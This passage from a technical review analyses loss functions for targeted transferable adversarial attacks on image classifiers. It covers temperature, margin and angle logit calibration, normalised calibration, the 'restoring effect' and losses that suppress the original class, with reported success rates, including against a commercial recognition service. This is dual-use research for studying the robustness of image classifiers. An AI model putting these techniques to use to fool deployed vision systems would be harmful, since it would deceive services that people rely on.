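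The idea seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' view that suppressing other classes is unnecessary. But their evidence came from a loss that can suppress a different class at every iteration, and suppressing one fixed class does not necessarily have the same drawback. Two of their results also support the 2023 diagnosis. The logit loss performed worse than cross-entropy when the target class was ranked second, and it removed the correct label from Google's answers no more often than cross-entropy did.

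The 2023 paper reports that its methods were effective in most of the attack frameworks it tested, on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also worked for low-ranked target classes and against defended models.

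## Rescaling the logits inside cross-entropy

The logit loss keeps raising the target logit but does not directly lower the logits of competing classes. Cross-entropy does lower them, but its gradient shrinks and the margin stops growing near 10. Weng and colleagues divide the logits by some quantity before the softmax and leave the rest of cross-entropy unchanged, aiming to keep suppressing competing classes while delaying the shrinking of the gradient. If the loss normally saturates at a margin $v$, dividing all logits by $s$ should delay saturation until the unscaled margin reaches $v \times s$.

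They call this logit calibration, though calibration usually means adjusting a classifier so that its probabilities match how often it is right. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which picks the divisor, or temperature, that minimises cross-entropy on a separate calibration set. An attacker doesn't need accurate probabilities and can pick whichever divisor makes the attack transfer best.

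### Dividing by a constant

The simplest version borrows the temperature $T$ from distillation:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{T}, \qquad \frac{\partial J_T}{\partial \phi} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i \neq t} \tilde{p}_i \,(W_t - W_i)$$

The probabilities $\tilde{p}_i$ come from the scaled logits. If the target class's logit leads that of a single competing class by 10, plain cross-entropy gives the competitor a probability of $1/(1 + e^{10})$, or 0.000045. With $T = 5$, the margin shrinks to 2 and the competitor's probability rises to $1/(1 + e^{2})$, or 0.12. The gradient with respect to the competitor's logit is this probability multiplied by $1/T$, so it grows from 0.000045 to 0.024, about 500 times as large.

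The next table shows how several temperatures affect the last stage of the terrier example, where the logits are 14 for "teapot", 4 for "terrier" and 3 for "spaniel".

| $T$ | Probability of "teapot" | Size of its gradient entry | Share of the push against "terrier" | Share against "spaniel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 1 | 0.000000005 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.99994 | 0.00006 | 73% | 27% |
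| 5 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 55% | 45% |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.027 | 51% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 50% | 50% |

The gradient is largest at a moderate temperature, because softer probabilities enlarge it until the factor $1/T$ outweighs this effect. Normalised momentum and sign steps cancel these differences in size, but temperature still changes the direction of the step, because a higher temperature spreads the gradient more evenly over the competing classes.

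### Dividing by the gap between the two highest logits

A constant has to suit the surrogate, and an attacker may not know which value does. The margin-based version computes the divisor afresh at every iteration:

$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}$$

After the division, the two highest logits always differ by exactly 1. Once the target class has the highest logit, its probability is therefore

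$$\tilde{p}_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1} + \sum_{\text{others}} e^{-(\tilde{z}_t - \tilde{z}_i)}} < \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.731$$

Once the target class leads, the strongest competitor contributes $e^{-1}$ to the softmax denominator, and the other classes can only add to it. Before that, the target's probability is below one half. The competing classes therefore have at least 26.9% of the probability however long the attack runs, so the softmax cannot saturate on the target class.

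With 1,000 classes, the target's probability stays far below this limit. Suppose the target logit is 40, the original class's logit is 8, and half of the other 998 logits are +2 and half are −2. The surrogate's probability for the target class is almost 100%, but dividing the logits by 32 lowers it to 0.35%. The gradient then puts similar weight on lowering nearly every competing logit.

The gradient computation must treat the divisor as a constant. Otherwise, the scaled margin over the strongest competitor would stay at 1 whatever the attack did, and raising the target logit would shrink the scaled margins over all the weaker classes, which would increase the loss.

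Margin calibration scales the logits in the same way as MIFPE with $t = 1$. Yu and Xu designed MIFPE to counter rounding errors, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* later refined it. Weng and colleagues also contrast margin calibration with the targeted DLR loss, which divides by a difference of logits too but, unlike margin calibration, requires the original class.

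### The cosine between features and class weights

The weight vectors $W_i$ differ in length between classes. The third version removes the effect of these differences by dividing each logit by the lengths of $W_i$ and the feature vector $\phi$. If one ignores the constant $b_i$, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for a softmax over 1,000 classes. Even if the target class had a cosine of 1 and every other class −1, its probability would be only 0.7%. Weng and colleagues therefore drop the softmax here and minimise

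$$L_{\cos} = -\frac{W_t^\top \phi}{\|W_t\| \, \|\phi\|}$$

The cosine loss resembles the logit loss but ignores the length of the feature vector. An attack can raise the target logit by turning the features towards $W_t$ or by lengthening the feature vector. Lengthening it multiplies all logits (apart from their constant terms) by the same factor, so any competing positive logit rises too. If $\theta$ is the angle between the features and $W_t$, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the features has length $\sin\theta / \|\phi\|$, so unlike the gradient of the logit loss, it shrinks as the features align with the target.

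### Why a large temperature gives the logit loss

As $T$ grows, the scaled logits move closer together and every class's probability approaches $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of classes. The gradient for the features becomes

$$\frac{\partial J_T}{\partial \phi} \approx -\frac{1}{T} \left( W_t - \frac{1}{N} \sum_i W_i \right) \approx -\frac{W_t}{T}$$

The second step assumes that the weight vectors of all classes sum to about zero. The gradient of the logit loss is $-W_t$, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and differ in size by a factor of $T$, which the sign step removes. Weng and colleagues conclude that the logit loss is a special case of temperature calibration.

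They state the assumption without proving it, but there is good reason to expect it to hold. During the classifier's training, the gradient for $W_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,\phi$, and these gradients sum to zero over all classes, so gradient descent alone never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, pulls that sum towards zero. The assumption also agrees with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that an image's logits sum to nearly zero.

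The other approximation, equal probabilities, is stricter than necessary. The target class's own probability affects only the size of the gradient, since $W_t - W_t$ is zero. The direction depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the competing classes, so only their probabilities need to be roughly equal.

At the other extreme, as $T$ approaches zero, the gradient pushes down only the strongest competing logit, and its direction becomes that of the Carlini-Wagner loss. Changing the temperature moves the attack gradually between the two losses, with plain cross-entropy at $T = 1$.

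### The temperature sweep

Weng and colleagues tested eight temperatures under the conditions Zhao and colleagues had set. The table gives targeted success rates (%) after 300 iterations.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.5$ | 19.5 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| $T = 1$ (plain cross-entropy) | 42.7 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| $T = 2$ | 67.7 | 36.1 | 1.6 |
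| $T = 5$ | 77.8 | 47.5 | 7.8 |
| $T = 10$ | 77.0 | 49.3 | 11.7 |
| $T = 20$ | 74.3 | 46.2 | 13.8 |
| $T = 50$ | 72.7 | 44.8 | 14.5 |
| $T = 100$ | 72.3 | 44.7 | 13.9 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 43.5 | 13.9 |

The last two rows are within about a point of each other, as the derivation predicts. The target logit and the margin also changed in much the same way under the logit loss as under temperatures of 50 and 100.

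On ResNet-50, $T = 100$ trails $T = 5$ by 5.5 points even though it saturates later, so later saturation isn't all that matters. Here again, the temperature also changes the gradient's direction. At $T = 5$ the gradient puts more weight on the strongest competing classes, which seems to help on ResNet-50 as long as that weight isn't limited to one or two classes.

The results for $T = 5$ and $T = 10$ are probably similar because the shares at those temperatures are already close enough to produce similar steps. Weng and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to the sign step, which discards the size of the gradient. But the sign step discards the factor $1/T$ at $T = 1$ too, and the result there is 35 points lower.

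The best temperature depends on the surrogate. In further tests it was 10 for ResNet-18 and 20 for VGG-19, and Weng and colleagues suggest that, within one family of networks, those with fewer layers need a higher value. Four networks are little evidence for such a rule. The scale of the logits could matter as well, because a network whose logits are twice as large needs twice the temperature to produce the same probabilities. The choice of images, at least, had little influence. When Weng and colleagues attacked 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 photographs with ResNet-50, $T = 5$ came out best each time, with a success rate on DenseNet-121 of 92.0% to 92.6%. (These rates are high because the target was always the second-ranked class.)

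### How the three versions compare

The next table gives each version's targeted success rates (%) after 300 iterations and the average over all 12 pairs of the four standard networks.

| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | Average of 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 18.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 9.5 |
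| Logit loss | 71.8 | 43.5 | 13.9 | 3.0 | 22.4 |
| $T = 5$ | 77.8 | 47.5 | 7.8 | 3.3 | 22.9 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 47.2 | 14.5 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 21.6 |
| $T = 5$ with angle | 82.4 | 61.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 25.7 |

On average, every version does much better than plain cross-entropy, but the advantage over the logit loss is small and depends on the surrogate. Combining $T = 5$ with the angle loss scores 18 points higher than the logit loss when attacks transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, but almost 12 points lower from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121. Adding margin calibration to a constant temperature brought no clear benefit, which Weng and colleagues attribute to the two gradients having similar directions.

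*Two Heads Are Better Than One* independently reran the comparison with 200 iterations and found a smaller gain for the margin version. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the margin version reached 71.0%, compared with 70.0% for the logit loss. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, it did worse than the logit loss, at 7.5% against 10.2%.

The gains also shrank outside the four networks. On Google's image recognition service, Weng and colleagues made the target class appear for 16 of 100 images with the logit loss, 15 with $T = 5$ and 12 with the margin version. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and DeiT-B as the victim, both vision transformers, no loss exceeded a 2% success rate after 20 iterations, and longer runs overfitted to the surrogate.

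Calibration did improve results when combined with a stronger input transformation. Object-based diverse input (ODI) projects the image onto the surface of a 3D object, such as a pillow or a book, before the surrogate sees it. With ResNet-50 as surrogate, ODI with its logit loss had an average success rate of 53.4% on nine victim models. Replacing that loss with calibrated cross-entropy raised the average to 55.5% with $T = 5$ and to 57.2% with the margin version.

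### Training a generator with scaled logits

The losses can also train a generator. Weng and colleagues used TTP's training set-up (ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 50,000 ImageNet photographs and ten target classes) but replaced its feature-matching loss. The table gives the percentage of validation images that the networks assigned to the target class.

| Training loss | Average of five networks, surrogate included | Average of the four victims |
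|---|---|---|
| TTP's own loss | 83.1 | 79.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| $T = 5$ | 92.0 | 90.2 |
| Margin | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Angle | 94.7 | 93.6 |

Weng and colleagues report that $T = 5$ raises the average success rate from 80.2% to 92.0%. This average includes the surrogate, on which every loss succeeds at least 97% of the time, so it understates the gain in transfer, which is 14 points on the victims alone. Unlike TTP, these generators need no photographs of the target class.

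Plain cross-entropy may be especially unsuitable for training a generator. A generator learns from many images at once, and images that already fool the surrogate contribute almost nothing to the batch's average gradient. Generator training has no per-image sign step to correct this. Scaling the logits keeps these images in the average, so training can continue to strengthen their perturbations.

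### Failures on VGG-16 and on low-ranked targets

Images computed with the angle loss rarely transfer when VGG-16 is the surrogate. Their success rate was 0.5% on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, compared with 11.6% and 13.9% for the logit loss. Weng and colleagues do not identify the cause. The problem arises when VGG networks are surrogates, not when they are victims, since images computed on ResNet-50 with the angle loss had a 65.2% success rate on VGG-16. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, combining the angle loss with $T = 20$ raised the success rate on DenseNet-121 to 13.3%.

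The margin version did badly when the target class started at a low rank. The table gives targeted success rates (%) from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121.

| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Logit loss | $T = 5$ | Margin | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 77.4 | 83.7 | 91.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 |
| 10th | 58.6 | 83.2 | 88.7 | 81.7 | 89.1 |
| 200th | 26.9 | 74.5 | 77.1 | 61.3 | 80.3 |
| 500th | 23.7 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 51.6 | 79.2 |
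| 800th | 16.7 | 64.9 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 76.1 |
| 1,000th | 7.0 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 23.0 | 66.3 |

For the lowest-ranked class, the margin version succeeded on 23.0% of images and the logit loss on 52.4%. One possible reason is that the two highest logits both belong to competing classes at first, so the gap between them doesn't involve the target's logit. If that gap is only 0.2, dividing by it acts like a temperature of 0.2, which sharpens the softmax even more than the harmful $T = 0.5$. This phase probably lasts more iterations for a low-ranked target.

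Some of the figures also look odd. The standard test assigns target classes at random, so its results should be close to those for middle ranks. They are for the logit loss (71.8% in the standard test, 71.5% at rank 500) and for $T = 5$ (77.8% and 75.8%), but the margin version scored 76.5% in the standard test and only 51.6% at rank 500, and cross-entropy scored 42.7% and 23.7%. Zhao and colleagues measured 25.1% for cross-entropy on the lowest-ranked class, compared with 7.0% here, although the two groups' figures for the logit loss nearly agree. The test by rank may have used a different setting that affects cross-entropy and the margin version more than the other losses, possibly momentum without normalisation. If so, the margin version's weakness may be smaller than it appears in the table.

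### Normalised logit calibration

No single version suits every surrogate, so an attacker with a new network would have to test several. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, tried to make this testing unnecessary. For each of the 1,000 standard images, they computed the gap between the highest logit and the mean logit $\mu$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the logits, on several networks. The gap varied greatly between images but had a similar distribution on every network, while $\sigma$ also differed between networks. They reasoned that evening out these differences should help transfer.

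Their first attempt, the Gaussian version, standardises the logits as $(z_i - \mu)/(\sigma T)$. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the softmax, so this amounts to dividing by $\sigma T$. It beat the logit loss but mostly trailed the 2023 calibrations. Weng and colleagues blame $\sigma$, which grows as the target logit rises and in their view makes the probabilities too even. The final version therefore uses both quantities:

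$$\tilde{z}_i = \frac{z_i}{C}, \qquad C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\sigma \, T}$$

The divisor $C$ is the number of standard deviations by which the highest logit exceeds the mean, divided by $T$. A larger $T$ therefore makes the softmax sharper, the opposite of its effect in the temperature version. Weng and colleagues use $T = 2$ for all surrogates.

The next table shows how the divisors change as the target logit rises. The other logits are made up, with 8 for the original class and +2 or −2 for each of the remaining 998 classes.

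| Target logit | Gap between the two highest | Standard deviation | $C$ with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 32 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 140 | 132 | 4.9 | 14.4 |

In this example, $C$ stays within the range of temperatures that did well in the sweep. With $T = 2$, $C$ cannot exceed 15.8, because no value in a set of 1,000 can lie more than 31.6 standard deviations above the mean. The gap between the two highest logits has no upper limit, so late in a long attack the margin version behaves like a very high temperature, and therefore like the logit loss. This may explain its good results on VGG-16, where high temperatures work better.

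The example fits the paper's own explanation less well. $C$ grows faster than $\sigma$, so growth alone cannot have held back the Gaussian version. $C$ also does not remove differences in scale between networks. If all logits double, $z_{(1)} - \mu$ and $\sigma$ also double, so $C$ stays the same and the scaled logits double too.

Weng and colleagues compared the versions on 16 victim models, including the surrogate, five transformers and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. All attacks used a variant of diverse inputs that shrinks the padded image back to its original size. The table gives average targeted success rates (%) after 300 iterations.

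| Surrogate | Logit loss | $T = 5$ | $T = 10$ | Margin | Gaussian | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8 | 37.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 57.0 | 60.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 25.4 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

The normalised version leads on three of the four surrogates, but it beats the best 2023 calibration by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. The paper's other results show that differences this small are unreliable. A second table lists the same attack with the normalised loss at 59.6% for the adversarially trained surrogate and 25.3% for DenseNet-121, and the DenseNet-121 figure would put it slightly below $T = 5$.

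The gain over the logit loss was larger with clean feature mixup, a form of feature mixing that uses unmodified images. The average rose from 58.2% to 62.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 49.2% to 53.5% with DenseNet-121. With Inception-v3, the average barely changed, from 27.8% to 27.9%.

When the attack also averaged gradients over copies of the image with reduced pixel values, the normalised loss did slightly worse than the logit loss with all four surrogates. Weng and colleagues suspect that these copies change the magnitude of the features. That would fit the formula, since $C$ stays the same when all logits shrink in the same proportion.

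## Why the original class comes back on another model

Replacing cross-entropy and rescaling its logits both aim to widen the margion on the surrogate, but an attack with a wide margin there can still fail because the victim outputs the original photograph's class. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, call this the restoring effect. In their example, they attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, towards "church" with momentum, diverse inputs and gradient smoothing. The attack lowered the probability of "bulbul" from 0.96 to 0.0 on the surrogate, ResNet-50. Inception-v3, which was not used in the attack, gave the attacked image a probability of 0.87 for "bulbul".

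The restoring effect is a difference between two models given the same finished image, although its name suggests a change over time. On Inception-v3, "bulbul" may have remained the top class throughout the attack. A return of the original class between iterations on the surrogate would be a different effect, and there is no comparable evidence for it. The logit curves that Weng and colleagues recorded on ResNet-50 show no such return, but they are averages over 50 images, so a brief return on a single image might not show.

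One photograph doesn't show how common the effect is, and targeted attacks rarely transfer between the two models used in this example. Zhao and colleagues found that 49 of 100 images computed with cross-entropy kept their correct label on Google's image recognition service, which gives a rough idea of the frequency. The original class can also disappear. In a 2016 example from Liu and colleagues, the labelling service Clarifai described a photograph of a junco, a small bird, with words such as "sparrow" and "pigeon". After an attack towards "eel", the top labels included "underwater" and "fish" but no bird.

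### A probability of zero can hide a high logit

A softmax probability near zero means only that some other class has a much higher logit. The next table adds a victim model to the terrier example and uses new invented logits. For simplicity, both models start with the same logits, and each logit changes 40% as much on the victim as on the surrogate.

| Class | Logit before, both models | Surrogate logit after | Surrogate probability after | Victim logit after | Victim probability after |
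|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier (original class) | 12 | 11 | 0.0001 | 11.6 | 0.94 |
| Spaniel | 8 | 7 | 0.000002 | 7.6 | 0.02 |
| Teapot (target class) | 1 | 20 | 0.9999 | 8.6 | 0.05 |

On the surrogate, the probability of "terrier" falls from 0.98 to 0.0001, although its logit falls by only 1. Nearly all of the drop comes from the teapot logit, which rises by 19. The same perturbation raises the victim's teapot logit by only 7.6, too little to overtake "terrier".

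If $r$ is the fraction of the change that carries over to the victim, the victim predicts "teapot" when $1 + 19r > 12 - r$, so $r$ must exceed 0.55. If the attack had also lowered the surrogate's terrier logit to 0, roughly the average logit in a real classifier, any $r$ above about 0.35 would be enough. The surrogate would give "teapot" a probability of almost 100% in both cases, so its confidence can't be used to predict which image will transfer.

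Zeng and colleagues argue that suppressing the original class to an average level is still not enough. In the example, when $r = 0.3$, the victim's terrier logit falls only to 8.4 and stays above its teapot logit, which reaches 6.7.

More generally, suppose the original class leads the target class by $a$ on both models before the attack, and the attack reaches a margin of $b$ on the surrogate. The target class then overtakes the original class on the victim if

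$$r > \frac{a}{a + b}$$

With $a = 11$, $r$ must exceed 0.52 if the final margin is 10, but only 0.27 if it is 30. The restoring effect is therefore more likely when the margin stops growing.

### Why the victim still recognises the original object

Real victim models don't scale every change by the same fraction. They have learned different features, so their decision boundaries lie in somewhat different places. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) found that the boundaries of different models are close together in arbitrary directions. It also estimated that adversarial examples span a space of about 25 dimensions and that two models share a significant fraction of it. This helps explain why attacks transfer at all, but an image just past one model's boundary can still fall short of another's.

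Models also respond differently to the same perturbation. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: the second model makes the same mistake as the first, makes a different mistake, or isn't fooled. The same mistake was more common than a different one, but different mistakes occurred even between similar models and at every perturbation size. Waseda and colleagues trace these mistakes to non-robust features, patterns that help a model predict a class but mean nothing to a person. Two models can use the same pattern in different ways. The restoring effect belongs to the third outcome, and a similar explanation is plausible. If the victim makes little use of the pattern that the surrogate associates with "teapot", it may still classify the photograph as a terrier.

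*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) offers a related explanation, that the surrogate and victim models rely on different image regions for the target class. The paper uses Grad-CAM, a method that marks the regions that contribute most to a class's score. In one adversarial image computed on VGG-16, the surrogate, with the target class "marmoset", VGG-16 relied on the lower part of a flower crown, while ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the picture. The attack failed on all three victims. Over 200 images, the surrogate's regions for the target class covered only 38% of the corresponding regions on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and 25% on Inception-v3.

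By contrast, earlier work that *Everywhere Attack* cites found that models tend to rely on overlapping regions of an image for the correct class. This would explain why failed attacks so often end in the original class. The evidence for "terrier" is in regions that every model uses, but the attack may have put the evidence for "teapot" in regions that only the surrogate uses.

One test of this explanation used a modified attack that also planted the target class in separate blocks of the image. With cross-entropy loss and VGG-16 as the surrogate, coverage rose to between 50% and 65%, and the average targeted success rate rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. The result supports the location explanation, but attacking isolated blocks is also a strong input transformation, which could account for some of the gain.

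### How cross-entropy stops pushing the original class down

The vanishing gradient and the restoring effect are connected because cross-entropy pushes each competing logit down in proportion to its probability. For "terrier" in the example, this push has a strength of 0.98 on the unmodified photograph and 0.0001 at the end of the attack. Once the surrogate no longer outputs "terrier", the loss therefore does little to lower the "terrier" logit further, although fooling the victim may require it.

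Normalised momentum complicates the argument because it removes the overall shrinkage of the gradient. The outcome then depends on how the push is divided among the competing classes. "Terrier" keeps a large share while it is the strongest competitor, but classes that resemble the target can overtake it. Zeng and colleagues note that when the target class is "bulbul", other birds such as "jay" and "jacamar" may also score highly on the attacked image.

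Suppose "pitcher" has risen to 14 along with "teapot", while "terrier" is still at 11. "Pitcher" then receives 95% of the push and "terrier" 5%. The attack now mostly separates "teapot" from "pitcher" on the surrogate, even though the victim model may still classify the image as a dog.

The logit loss has no term that lowers the original class's logit, and raising the target logit lowers it very little unless the features of the two classes conflict. If all 1,000 logits sum to zero, as Zhang and colleagues found they nearly do, a rise of 19 in the target logit lowers the others by an average of only 0.019.

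Keeping the gradient from vanishing is therefore not enough to prevent the restoring effect. In the Google test, for example, the logit loss removed the correct label no more often than cross-entropy did.

### Where the failed images end up

Li and colleagues measured this problem in 2020, before it had a name. In their test on six ordinary networks, they sorted transferred images into three groups, according to whether the held-out network output the target class, another wrong class or the original class.

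Replacing cross-entropy with the Poincaré loss moved more images into the target class, but it also left more of them in the original class, so fewer ended up in other wrong classes. With diverse inputs, the share in the target class rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points over the six networks. If the original class's average share also rose, the share in other wrong classes fell by more than 6.8 points. The paper shows the three shares as bars without printed values, so the size of the increase in the original class is uncertain.

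Li and colleagues suggest that the Poincaré loss finds a minimum for the target class that may lie close to the boundary of the original class. A more specific reason, based on the formula for the loss, is that when the normalised logits lie near the centre of the Poincaré ball, the loss pushes every positive competing logit down with the same strength, however high it is. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 classes, a target logit of 20 and an original logit of 8, the push on the original logit is only about 1% as strong as the push on the target logit. Cross-entropy starts by pushing the two almost equally, and it keeps pushing the original class strongly until the surrogate changes its output. Some images in this experiment did not reach the target class on their surrogates, so cross-entropy may have kept pushing their original class strongly to the end.

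Adding the triplet term reduced the number of images that stayed in the original class. Li and colleagues also mapped the attacked images with t-SNE, which places similar items close together in two dimensions. Without the triplet term, the attacked images were harder to separate from their true class. Such maps can distort distances, so the three-way count is better evidence.

### High-scoring classes stay high on other models

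Classes other than the original can also keep the target class from becoming the model's top prediction. Zeng and colleagues ranked classes by their probability on ResNet-50, left out the original class, and compared ranks 2 to 500 with ranks 501 to 1,000. The higher-ranked group also had the higher average probability on Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, for both unmodified and attacked photographs.

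The result helps an attacker because the surrogate's scores partly indicate which classes will compete on an unknown victim. It also partly addresses the concern that the victim's strongest competitor will be a class the surrogate ranks low.

But the comparison is too coarse to identify which classes threaten the attack. Probabilities sum to one, so the average over 499 classes cannot exceed 0.2%. If a victim assigned 5% to the surrogate's second-ranked class and almost nothing to the other classes in either group, the higher-ranked group would still have the higher average. The figures don't show that a class ranked 50th or 400th on the surrogate threatens the attack. Counting how often the class at each surrogate rank is the victim's top prediction would be more informative.

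Some persistence is also expected without any attack. Any competent classifier gives other dog breeds high scores on a photograph of a terrier, and a small perturbation leaves most of that resemblance intact. The pattern still holds after the attack, which is more telling, because some of the classes that then score highly on the surrogate are similar to the target class.

### An odd result with Inception-v3

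A target class is normally harder to reach if the surrogate assigns it a low probability. Zeng and colleagues confirmed this for ResNet-50 by comparing random target classes with the least likely class for each photograph. But the least likely class transferred slightly better when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. The table gives targeted success rates (%), averaged over the three other standard networks. The last row shows results for their own loss, which lowers the scores of the original class and other high-scoring classes.

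| Loss | ResNet-50, random target | ResNet-50, least likely target | Inception-v3, random target | Inception-v3, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.4 | 14.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Po+Trip | 33.6 | 21.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Logit loss | 47.0 | 31.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Suppression loss | 49.3 | 33.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The differences for Inception-v3 are small but consistent in direction. With the logit loss and ResNet-50 as the victim, the least likely class had 38 successes in 1,000 instead of 24. It did better in 11 of the 12 combinations of loss and victim and tied in the twelfth. These tests are not independent, because they share the same photographs and surrogate.

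Two later papers from the same research group show the pattern again, but they repeat many of the 2023 figures unchanged, so they are not independent replications. The most useful addition is a test of clean feature mixup in *Everywhere Attack*, where success rates were much higher. With Inception-v3 as the source model, the average success rate over four victims was 12.7% for random targets and 13.4% for the least likely ones. Adding the block-by-block attack raised these rates to 26.8% and 30.2%. When VGG-16 was the victim, however, feature mixup alone did worse with the least likely targets.

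Zeng and colleagues attribute the result to the restoring effect. In the victim models' probabilities, they found that with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the original class was less likely to return when the attack aimed at the least likely class. They do not report the size of the difference or explain why other surrogates behave differently.

The geometry of the last layer suggests one possible reason. A class is least likely when its weight vector points away from the image's features, while the original class's weight vector points towards them. The two vectors probably point in opposing directions, so raising the target logit also lowers the original one. Raising the logit of a random target class would lower the original logit less. The same should hold for ResNet-50, but there the greater distance to an unlikely class may outweigh the benefit.

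If indirect suppression fully explained the advantage, suppressing the original class directly should remove most of it, but the evidence is mixed. The suppression loss in the table reduces the gap only from 1.4 points to 1.1. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* fine-tunes finished images by strengthening features of the target class and weakening those of the original class. After this step, images that started from the logit loss did better with random targets (11.3% against 10.2%), but those from the margin version of cross-entropy still did better with the least likely targets (10.2% against 8.4%).

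The choice of target classes could also explain the higher success rate. Random assignment spreads the targets over many classes, whereas the same few classes may be least likely for many photographs. If attacks towards those few classes happen to transfer well from Inception-v3, the success rate would rise for a reason unrelated to the original class. An experiment could separate the two explanations by using the same set of target classes in both conditions and changing only which photograph gets which target.

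## Loss terms that push away from the original and other competing classes

An attack can lower the original class's score directly instead of relying on the target class to overtake it. Li and colleagues added a term for this purpose to the Poincaré loss in 2020. In 2023, Zeng and colleagues added the original class's logit to the logit loss, and then also suppressed other high-scoring classes.

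### The triplet term

Triplet losses come from metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Such a loss compares an anchor with a positive example, which should be near it, and a negative example, which should be far from it. Li and colleagues use the logit vector $z$ of the attacked image as the anchor, the one-hot label $e_t$ of the target class as the positive example and the one-hot label $e_y$ of the original class as the negative one:

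$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\{0,\ D(z, e_t) - D(z, e_y) + \gamma\}, \qquad D(z, e) = 1 - \frac{|z \cdot e|}{\|z\|_2 \, \|e\|_2}$$

The angular distance $D$ is 0 when the two vectors lie along the same line and 1 when they are perpendicular. It does not depend on the length of $z$, so an attack cannot lower the term by scaling all the logits. Li and colleagues set the margin $\gamma$ to 0.007 and add the term to the Poincaré loss with a weight of 0.01.

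A one-hot label picks out a single logit, which simplifies the term to

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{|z_y| - |z_t|}{\|z\|_2} + 0.007\right\}$$

If the target and original logits are both positive, the term is therefore zero once the target logit exceeds the original by 0.7% of the logit vector's length. The table shows how early this happens for the invented classifier used earlier, in which half of the other 998 logits are +2 and half are −2.

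| Original logit | Target logit | Probability of the target class | Triplet term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 0.0000001 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | almost 1 | 0 |

The triplet term becomes zero once the target logit leads the original by half a logit. Before then, it matters more than its weight of 0.01 suggests, because the Poincaré loss hardly acts on the original class. In the first row, the weighted triplet term pushes the original logit down about eight times as strongly as the Poincaré loss does. The term stops contributing when the image has only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary, although such images are the most likely to be assigned their original class by a victim model.

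The measured gains are small. In the test with diverse inputs, the term raised the held-out average from 35.9% to 38.0%. This increase came from all six ordinary networks, which gained between 1.0 and 4.0 percentage points each. With gradient smoothing, the average rose from 38.3% to 39.4%. The term never added more than 1.7 points against the three adversarially trained networks.

Much of the gain probably comes from images that would otherwise have failed on the surrogates too. With diverse inputs, the term also raised success on the surrogates themselves, from 85.2% to 88.2%. Without the term, the held-out rate was 42% of the surrogate rate. At that same ratio, the improvement on the surrogates would have raised the held-out rate to 37.2%, which accounts for 1.3 of the 2.1 points gained. This is consistent with a term that acts only until the target class scores highest. Diverse inputs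 can reactivate the term when a resized copy of the image is no longer classified as the target, but in a 300-iteration attack on one ordinary surrogate, the term is probably zero most of the time.

### Subtracting the original class's logit

The first part of the suppression attack by Zeng and colleagues has no such cut-off. It minimises

$$L_{\text{combine}} = -(z_t - \beta_1 z_y), \qquad \beta_1 = 0.2$$

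This has the same form as the simplified loss used earlier to illustrate the balanced logit loss, with $\lambda = 0.2$. Unlike cross-entropy's, its push against the original class does not fade as the attack succeeds.

The loss can push the original logit far below average, which Zeng and colleagues consider necessary because of the restoring effect. But it has no lower limit, so it also uses part of the perturbation budget on a class that may no longer be competing. A weight well below 1 limits this waste.

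### Orthogonal and opposite pushes

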